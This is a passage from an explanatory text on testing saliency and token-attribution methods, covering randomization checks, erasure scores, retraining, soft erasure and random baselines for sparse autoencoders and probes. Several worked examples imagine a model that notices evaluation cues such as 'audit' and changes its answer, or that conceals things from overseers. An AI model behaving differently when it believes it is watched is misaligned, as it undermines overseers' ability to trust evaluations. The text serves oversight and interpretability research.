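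The other way is to randomize the labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 8, and trained a new model until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those pictures. It could do this only by memorizing them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its heat maps with those of a model trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures for both. If a model were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations would have nothing to do with the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

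They compared two maps using the Spearman rank correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values, so that strong evidence for and against a class counts the same in the second case. They also used two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and the other measure compares the directions of their edges.

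Plain gradients passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarse map of important regions. Guided Backprop produces much cleaner maps by setting negative values to zero at each step as it computes the gradient back through the network, but it failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many of the model's layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, also failed. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit and would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know the labels were shuffled.

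Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles that of Guided Backprop. A small network with one random filter shows how this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. Across a patch of plain sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At the outline of a bird, the pattern and the gradient change, so the outline appears in the map. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted next to the label "bird" will naturally think the classifier has recognized the bird.

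### Integrated gradients and the missing signs

In the integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, as did SSIM, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Gradient times input behaved the same way.

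The cause is the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula for integrated gradients, which depends on the image but not on the model. Suppose a strip of four pixels has values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black, and the baseline is black. If the trained model's average gradients along the path are 0.8, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.4, the scores are 0, 0, 0.6 and −0.4. If a random model's average gradients are −0.5, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, the scores are 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.5. The absolute values are almost the same in the two maps because a black pixel gets 0 from any model, but the signs are opposite at the last two pixels.

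Sundararajan and Taly (2018), responding to an earlier version of the study, defended the method, which they had helped to invent. They blamed the poor result on the analysis, which had ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels whose score is zero because of the chosen baseline. Their defense has merit, since the sign distinguishes evidence for an output from evidence against it. But many heat maps show only the size of each score, so Adebayo and colleagues were right to worry that a reader could easily mistake a random model's map for a real explanation.

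### Why text behaves differently

None of these experiments involved language. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascading test on BERT, a transformer they had trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They also ran it on Inception for comparison. They computed integrated gradients both in the usual way and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

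On images, the factor made a large difference. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the usual version. With BERT, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomized. The median cosine similarity and median rank correlation between the old and new scores were both close to zero, although individual results varied more than for images.

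The difference comes from how a token gets its score. A pixel's brightness goes into its score directly, but a token is represented by an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its score is the sum of each number multiplied by its average gradient. Suppose a token's embedding is (3, −2, 1), the baseline is zero, and the trained model's average gradients are (0.5, 0.5, −0.2). The products are 1.5, −1 and −0.2, which sum to 0.3. With random gradients of (−0.1, 0.6, 0.4), the products are −0.3, −1.2 and 0.4, which sum to −1.1. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so the score retains little of the embedding's pattern. Text also has no equivalent of a black pixel, unless a token's embedding equals the baseline.

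This protection depends on keeping the signs when adding up the values. Adding up absolute values instead gives 2.7 for the trained model and 1.9 for the random one, so the token looks important in both and the problem with images returns. Even with signed values, a token whose embedding has an unusually large norm will tend to get a large positive or negative score from any model, because the spread of a random sum grows with the norm of the vector. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested one BERT model on one dataset, so their result is a reason for optimism about signed token scores but doesn't settle the matter for a current language model.

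In the label test on BERT, the explanations for the model trained on shuffled labels looked quite different from the originals, which counts as a pass. However, two other measures of an explanation's quality (how well the scores predict the effect of small changes to the input, and how stable they are under such changes) hardly differed between the models. An overseer can't use those measures to tell whether a model learned anything real, because an explanation can be accurate even when the model has only memorized shuffled labels.

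### Does a failure show that the method is at fault?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, doubted that similar maps from a trained and an untrained model show that an attribution method is faulty. An MNIST picture contains a single handwritten digit on a black background. A trained model should respond to the digit, and an untrained one probably will too, because nothing else is there. The two maps may therefore agree because both are correct. Photographs in ImageNet, the dataset used to train Inception, often show one centred object, which creates a milder form of the same problem.

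They put this in the language of causal inference. The question is whether changing the model changes the map, but the choice of task affects both the trained model and the pictures on which people test it. The task is therefore a confounder, and a fair test should cover several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map that a method produces for picture x and model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained model. The sum weights each task by its probability given the picture. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect used only the natural task for each dataset.

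Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained model should rely on different parts of the image than an untrained one. They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a model to identify the incomplete ones. On complete digits, Guided Backprop's maps for this model differed clearly from its maps for a random one. They also placed two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both highlighted only the espresso for the trained model, but highlighted both pictures for an untrained one.

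Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but they had designed the task and knew where the model had to look. Their examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop does not depend on the model. Its maps are still not safe to rely on for ordinary photographs, where a viewer couldn't tell from the map whether the model had ever been trained on images of birds. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it. But they worry that nearly every method passes once the tasks are fair, so the test no longer helps to choose between methods.

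### Does more change mean a better method?

Researchers soon began to rank methods by how much their maps changed under randomization. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this ranking conflicts with one based on how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring regions of an image are blurred. In the blurring test, on 1,000 photographs, Guided Backprop clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three under randomization.

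Part of the conflict comes from how people measure similarity. Binder and colleagues proved that, if the maps from the original and randomized models never correlate negatively, the expected SSIM is lowest when they are uncorrelated. A map of pure noise therefore gets an excellent score on the test. Gradients in deep networks are quite noisy, so some of their success may have nothing to do with how well they reflect the model.

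The rest comes from randomizing from the output downwards. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights are, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one of two equally large groups of units is at least five times as active as the other, a theorem in the paper shows that, with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a unit that stays active. Finally, residual connections carry information past a randomized layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The model had not changed much, so its explanation shouldn't have changed much either.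 Transformers have residual connections around every layer, so randomizing one layer of a language model is probably also a weak test.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is good only for a yes-or-no answer about whether randomization has an effect. The defenders largely agree. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, two of whom had also worked on the critique, tried to repair it. One of their versions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, so that a method gains less from noise. The gradient methods then looked worse, and the largest gap between methods on one network shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM. The other version randomizes the whole model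 at once and doesn't compare the maps directly:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

ξ is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how disordered they are, e is the original map and ê is the map for the random model. A random model's output is less orderly than a trained model's, so a faithful map should become more disordered too, and q should be positive. By this measure Guided Backprop came out ahead of plain gradients, which reverses the 2018 ranking. No method won on every dataset, and in some settings random scores still didn't come last. Hedström and colleagues report that all the methods they tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test.

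Even that test depends on the choice of measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which proposes a self-explaining image classifier, compared its explanations for 28 pictures before and after randomizing all the weights.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE, which hides random parts of the picture | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
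| Attention rollout (a variant) | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE's maps look identical before and after randomization by cosine similarity, but unrelated by the other two measures, since unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top regions by chance. Cosine similarity is high whenever all the scores are positive and of similar size. For example, scores of (1, 1.1, 1) and (1.1, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, although the highest score has moved. Attention weights are never negative, so their cosine similarity can be misleadingly high too. An overseer who looks mainly at the darkest few words should compare the top of the ranking.

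### What passing proves

Passing this test shows that a method's attributions depend on the model's weights only if the method gives the same map each time it is run on the same model. A program that printed new random numbers on every run would pass without using the model. Running the method twice on the unchanged model can rule this out. If those two maps agree and the map for the randomized model differs, the change in weights must have caused the difference.

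This comparison doesn't show whether the right token has the top score. Suppose integrated gradients give the four words of "The staff were wonderful" scores of 0.02, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.8. Now define a shifted method that gives each word the score of the word after it, and gives the last word the score of the first. Its scores are 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.02, so it highlights "were". After the model is randomized, the shifted method moves the new scores in the same way, so the rank correlation and cosine similarity between its maps before and after randomization are the same as for integrated gradients. The shifted method therefore gets the same result on either test, even though it highlights the wrong word whenever integrated gradients highlight the right one.

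If a BiLSTM attends to "was" for information it carried over from "waste", its attention weights point to the wrong word, even though they would change if someone randomized the model. Hedström and colleagues warn that no single test is enough to judge an explanation.

The test is still worth running on an individual heat map. Suppose the word "audit" gets the highest score in a prompt, and an overseer suspects that the model has noticed it is under observation. If "audit" also scores highest in several randomized copies of the model, the score is no evidence for the suspicion. If it scores highest only in the trained model, the score depends at least partly on training. The overseer still has to check whether the answer changes without the word, and then whether the word mattered because it suggested observation or because the prompt was about accounting.

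### Random baselines for newer tools

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to tools for examining the internals of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can understand. To check this on a large scale, they have one language model write a description of a feature, and then have a model use the description to predict which tokens activate it. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

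*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with ones trained on copies of those models with random weights. Features from the trained models had higher automated interpretability scores in the smallest models, but the scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where a token got a new random embedding each time it occurred.

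The features differed, though. In the random models, a feature typically responded to one token or a handful of tokens, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. A feature that responds to so few tokens gets a high score because a description such as "the word 'bank'" is easy to write and verify, even though the model didn't need to learn anything to have that feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines and measuring how abstract features are.

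Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one baseline they fixed the directions that represent the features at random values, in another they let those directions move only slightly from a random start, and in a third they fixed the part that decides when each feature is active. They report these results for autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

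| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The table shows that good results on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports this. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, and three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation. The table doesn't show that trained autoencoders are worthless, because each baseline had only one part frozen or restricted and so still learned something.

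Probes have a similar weakness. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, for instance to detect whether a text is positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. The 2025 paper ran a comparable test on a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the model's activity correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear if properly corrected for the number of comparisons. The probe succeeded because even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different internal activity, and the probe can learn from the labels which is which. A probe for deception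 could likewise do well by learning which words tend to appear in deceptive texts.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomized copies of the model and using the results as a statistical baseline. With 20 copies, a finding that is stronger in the trained model than in every copy has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper calls this a low bar and lists other baselines for narrower questions, such as randomizing one block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained version of the model. An overseer who wants to know whether later training taught a model to conceal something could use the version from before that training. A random network is less useful here because it can't write sentences, so almost any finding about concealment will look strong beside it.

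## Deleting the highlighted words

If randomizing the model changes a heat map, the heat map depends on what the model learned, but the output may still not have relied on the highlighted words. The obvious test is to delete those words and run the model again. Most automatic tests of attributions do something like this, but it is hard to know what a change in the output means.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

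DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two scores that many later papers use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, from film reviews to articles about clinical trials, in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model gives to its prediction y after reading the full input x, and let r be the highlighted tokens. Then

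comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r only)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the highlighted tokens. It also has low sufficiency, because those tokens alone are enough to keep the model confident. (The second name is confusing, since a lower number means that the tokens are more nearly sufficient.)

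Suppose a model gives a cautious answer a probability of 0.90. Deleting the top-scoring token lowers the probability to 0.40, while keeping only that token lowers it to 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. The model apparently relied heavily on the token, which is nearly enough to produce the answer by itself.

Most methods score every token, so someone has to decide how many to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results, then did the same with random scores for comparison. The table shows their results for two datasets. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Agreement with people is the area under a precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

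| Dataset and method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews: gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews: LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews: random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Inference: attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Inference: gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Inference: LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
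| Inference: random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention matched the human annotations best, while LIME matched them hardly better than chance but did best on both erasure scores. On the inference task, attention did better than random scores on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. LIME's success is a little less impressive than it looks, because its scores are computed by altering the text and recording how the output changes, which is close to what the test measures. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that their measures are the best possible, and they describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

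### Cues that cover for each other

Now suppose the cautious answer depends on two redundant cues, "evaluation" and "benchmark", as in the example at the start. Its probability is 0.90 with both cues present, 0.88 with either one deleted, and 0.30 with both deleted.

Each word alone has a comprehensiveness of only 0.02, although the pair has 0.60. If an overseer ranks tokens by deleting them one at a time, any filler word whose deletion lowers the probability to 0.87 will rank above both cues. And if another method correctly highlights "evaluation", the erasure test will make that highlight look like a mistake.

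Sufficiency can help here. If the model still gives 0.86 when it reads only "evaluation", the word's sufficiency is 0.04, which is very good. A word with good sufficiency and almost no comprehensiveness probably has a substitute somewhere in the text. The two numbers don't locate the substitute, but the overseer can look for it by deleting "evaluation" and scoring the remaining words again. Deleting "benchmark" then lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.30, so its score rises from 0.02 to 0.58.

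### Lost evidence or broken text

A large drop in confidence is also ambiguous. Deleting words produces an off-distribution input, one unlike the text the model was trained on. The model may lose confidence because the text is broken, even if the deleted words carried no evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it. An erasure test on that network would have attributed nearly all of its accuracy to the randomly chosen pixels.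 Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, so deleting 90% of the words in a text surely removes more information than deleting 90% of the pixels in a photograph.

Language models have a similar problem. In the tests by Basu and Chakraborty described earlier, the same attention scores did far better than random when the other words were deleted, but slightly worse than random when words from other texts replaced them.

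### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes an attribution for every training and test picture, then replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network is trained on the altered training set and tested on the altered test set. Because this network was trained on pictures with pixels replaced, a fall in accuracy should mean that information is missing. A good attribution method should produce a steeper fall than random deletion.

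By this standard, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than random on three large image datasets. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, were clearly better than random. The evaluation required 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained for each condition. That much retraining would be infeasible for a large language model.

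Besides taking a lot of compute, ROAR measures something slightly different from what an overseer wants to know. Hooker and colleagues illustrate the case for retraining with artificial data in which only four of the 16 features are informative about the label. They deleted the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until 75% of the features were gone.

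They treat the early fall as an artefact, but it partly reflects how the original model worked. All 16 features in this dataset share a strong noise signal, and a least-squares model (the kind they used) gives weight to the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore used those 12 features, although retraining shows that a new model could manage without them. The retraining result may be more useful to someone choosing an attribution method for a dataset, but an overseer is asking about the model that produced the output.

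Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of redundant features are removed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) addressed the second problem when they adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method highlights "great" and a mask token replaces it, a retrained model can still get the right answer from the second sentence, and the method gets no credit for a correct highlight. In their recursive version, they mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, recompute the attribution for the new model, mask another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked".

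On real hospital records labelled for diabetes, which are long and repetitive, gradients looked faithful only under the recursive version. Madsen and colleagues tested four methods across eight datasets and two kinds of model, and none was consistently the best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and were rarely worth it.

Another problem with retraining is that the positions of the masked words can reveal the correct label. If a method uses that label to compute its scores, it may mask different positions in positive and negative reviews, and the new model can learn to predict the label from the pattern.

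A method can also get a better ROAR score without revealing more about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before using them to decide which pixels to delete. Blurring uses neither the picture nor the model, so it can't add information about how the model works. But it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of the 81 comparisons with one type of filter and in 74 with another. The shape of the deleted area seems to be the reason. On one dataset, the retrained network had an accuracy of 71% after a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% after a random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Song and colleagues worked only with images, but a method that highlights whole phrases could have a similar advantage over one that highlights scattered words.

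### Training a model to expect gaps

A model doesn't need retraining for every test if it is trained from the start to handle missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) does this with RoBERTa, a transformer that learns language by filling in masked tokens. RoBERTa's original training masks only about 15% of each text, whereas an erasure test may mask up to 100%. Later training for a particular task can also undo what the model learned about the mask token.

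Their procedure changes only this later training, known as fine-tuning. In half of each batch, they mask a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%. They leave the other half intact so that the model can still read normal text. They then run the recursive erasure test on the same model without retraining it, so the result applies to the model they want to explain.

Random masking during training doesn't guarantee that the model can handle inputs masked according to an attribution method, such as a review with every emotional word missing. Madsen and colleagues therefore compare the model's internal activity on those inputs with its activity on randomly masked validation texts, and calculate a p-value. A low p-value is evidence that the inputs are off-distribution. Although a high one doesn't prove the opposite, it provides more reassurance than earlier erasure tests did.

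In tests of nine attribution methods on 16 classification datasets, methods that work by masking, such as leave-one-out, became consistently more faithful once the models had learned to read masked text, and generally did better than gradient-based methods. This suggests that some of leave-one-out's poor reputation comes from testing it on models without that training. The erasure test also required so little computation that a search algorithm could look directly for the highest-scoring deletion order. An attribution found this way will do well on the test by construction, so its score is not independent evidence in its favour.

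A 2026 paper turns this requirement into a definition. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an attribution can only be faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing any one token with a mask, and a stated tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions. Under "agreement", the change that the scores predict must be within ξ of the change that occurs:

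|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Under "validity", the interventions must be ones that the model was trained on or that its training explicitly prepared it for.

The two redundant cues show why a claim that scores are faithful has to specify which interventions it covers. Leave-one-out scores of 0.02 each for "evaluation" and "benchmark" perfectly predict the effect of deleting either word alone. But their sum predicts a change of 0.04 when both are deleted, and the observed change is 0.60.

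The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for masks because it was trained to reconstruct texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. It has 8 billion parameters, and its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so a model of a useful size can meet the condition. But an overseer judging someone else's finished model usually can't change how it was trained, and for most models in use, an erasure test with masks or blanks fails the validity condition.

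That condition may be stricter than necessary. If an overseer changes "the annual audit" to "the annual picnic", the result is ordinary English, and the model has read a great deal of ordinary English whether or not anyone trained it for this particular edit. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build a score on this idea. They compare the probability of the response given the actual prompt with its average probability over all the tokens that could have stood in the same place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one:

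A = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

For example, suppose the rest of the prompt leaves three candidates for one position: "audit" with probability 0.5, "report" with 0.3 and "meeting" with 0.2. The response has probability 0.8 after "audit", 0.2 after "report" and 0.1 after "meeting". The average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48, so the score for "audit" is log(0.8/0.48), or about 0.51.

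This calculation avoids broken text, but redundancy can still hide a word's influence. If the rest of the prompt makes "audit" 98% certain, the average is almost 0.8 and the score is almost zero, even though changing the word to "report" would cut the probability of the response to 0.2. The exact calculation also has to consider the whole vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tried it on only seven short prompts and eight small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, so it is too early to say how well it works on the long prompts overseers deal with.

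### Soft erasure and the number of words kept

Another attempt to limit the damage is to delete tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Zhao and Aletras proposed two such measures in 2023, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, and Zhao and Shan adapted them in 2024 to models that generate text. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and is replaced with zeros otherwise. Soft-NS measures how close the model's output stays to the original, relative to its output when every token is zero. Soft-NC removes the same token 80% of the time and measures how far the output moves from the original. Higher values on either measure indicate better attributions.

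Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed in January 2026 that this isn't a fair comparison. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, and some methods simply give higher scores than others. A method that gives every token 0.9 will keep nearly the whole text and do very well on Soft-NS, despite having nothing to say about which tokens matter. These are the uncorrected results for film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

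| Method | Tokens kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |

Random scores beat every established method on Soft-NS. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, scored higher, and it also kept many tokens. Random scores had no such advantage on Soft-NC.

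Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on four tokens would keep 2.4 of them on average. If the target is 0.39, then α is 2, the scores become 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and the average number kept falls to 1.56. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens, and Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

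After the correction, random scores ranked last on sufficiency for both main models. Their average over five datasets was 0.427 on one model, against 0.459 to 0.505 for the other methods, and 0.365 on the other model, against 0.419 to 0.467. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM ranked first on comprehensiveness for both models, and no method dominated on sufficiency.

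The attribution methods had an advantage over random scores only when π was above about 0.5, meaning at least half of the text was involved. But people reading heat maps usually look at the darkest few words, which corresponds to a very low π. Huang and Chan don't know whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or whether the models need more context to do the task. They also note that a text with zeroed embeddings may still be unlike natural input, so the correction accounts for the number of words kept but does not address the off-distribution problem.

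### How much the ranking depends on the test

Papers that introduce an attribution method usually report that it outperforms earlier ones. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) present LTP, which traces a chosen output token back through the model in a single pass. They test it by zeroing the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens, which they call disruption, and by zeroing all the others, which they call recovery. These tests correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but both scores are the probability the model still gives the correct token, so low disruption and high recovery are good. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD reading-comprehension questions and IMDb film reviews.

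| Method | SQuAD disruption | SQuAD recovery | IMDb disruption | IMDb recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.64 | 52.39 | 84.44 | 85.93 |
| Attention, averaged | 17.06 | 89.46 | 79.89 | 91.42 |
| Attention rollout | 40.58 | 69.43 | 85.33 | 92.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.92 | 79.53 | 81.29 | 92.41 |
| DePass | 19.29 | 78.45 | 85.49 | 69.65 |
| LTP | 17.73 | 92.51 | 69.34 | 99.51 |

LTP does well throughout, although averaged attention slightly beats it on SQuAD disruption. On film reviews, attention rollout is a little worse than random by disruption but second only to LTP by recovery. DePass, which splits the model's internal states into contributions from each token, is far better than random on SQuAD but worse than random on both measures for film reviews. A developer who saw only one column of these results could reasonably choose a method that does worse than random in another.

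Jantsch and colleagues say that zeroing may push the model off-distribution. They checked their results against a more exact technique, overwriting internal activity and measuring the effect. The two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.80, but the check covered attention heads, so it doesn't show whether the token scores are right.

A method's ranking also depends on the model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods using Soft-NC and Soft-NS without the correction for the number of tokens kept. On a dataset of long-range word associations, integrated gradients rank third by Soft-NS with GPT-J 6B but seventh with Llama 3.1 70B. ContextCite, which estimates the influence of each part of a text from many deletions, has a Soft-NS of almost zero with GPT-J but ranks second with Llama. By Soft-NC, it ranks fifth with the same Llama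 model.

HETA scores 10.3 on Soft-NC with GPT-J, while no other method scores above 2.05. Some of that gap could reflect how much text was removed for each method, because Soft-NC removes more when a method assigns higher attribution scores. HETA also includes the effect of masking each token as one of its three components, which gives it the same kind of advantage that LIME had on ERASER.

### Testing a single heat map

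An overseer with one worrying output can compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the actual prompt instead of relying on these rankings, if the model's probabilities are available. Each measure needs only one extra run of the model.

The result of masking a highlighted word means little without a control. Suppose that masking "audit" lowers the probability of a cautious answer from 0.90 to 0.40. If masking other single words, chosen at random, leaves it between 0.85 and 0.90, a gap in the text isn't enough by itself to explain the fall. Replacing "audit" with another word that fits the sentence tests whether a gap is unusually disruptive in that position. If "picnic" also gives about 0.40, the overseer can be fairly confident that the output relied on "audit" in this prompt. If "picnic" gives 0.88, the first result probably came from the broken sentence. The replacement has to remove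 the suspected cue, though. If "inspection" gives 0.88, the model may have taken it as the same warning.

A good score supports the claim that the model relied on a word under the kind of deletion the overseer used. The claim should name that deletion so that someone else can check it, as in "masking this word lowered the probability by 0.50" rather than "this word was important." A poor score is much weaker evidence that the model ignored a word, because another cue may have kept the probability high after the word was deleted.

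## Finding shortcuts that researchers planted in a model

Researchers who run a randomization or erasure test usually don't know which tokens the model used. To avoid this problem, they can train a model to use a cue they chose, check that the model relies on it, and then see whether an attribution method gives the cue the top score.

A known cause is also useful for checking the test itself. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for a language model's internal features with the effects of changing those features. A correlation near zero could mean that the attributions are unfaithful, or that the experiment can't detect faithfulness even when it is present. To distinguish these, the paper uses pairs of sentences that differ by one deleted sentiment word. Each original sentence has exactly one such word, because a second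 would still convey the sentiment after the first was deleted.

### Made-up words in a text classifier

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a protocol for text. They started with real data: short film-review sentences (SST2), full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Then they invented the tokens #0 and #1 to build three shortcuts. In the simplest, #0 means the label is 0 and #1 means it is 1. In the "token in context" shortcut, those tokens determine the label only if another made-up token is also present. In the "ordered pair" shortcut, both tokens appear, and the label is 0 if #0 comes first and 1 if #1 does.

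To plant a shortcut, the researchers copied some of the real texts, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions and set the label to whatever the shortcut required. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts and left the label unchanged, so that the model had to learn the combination.

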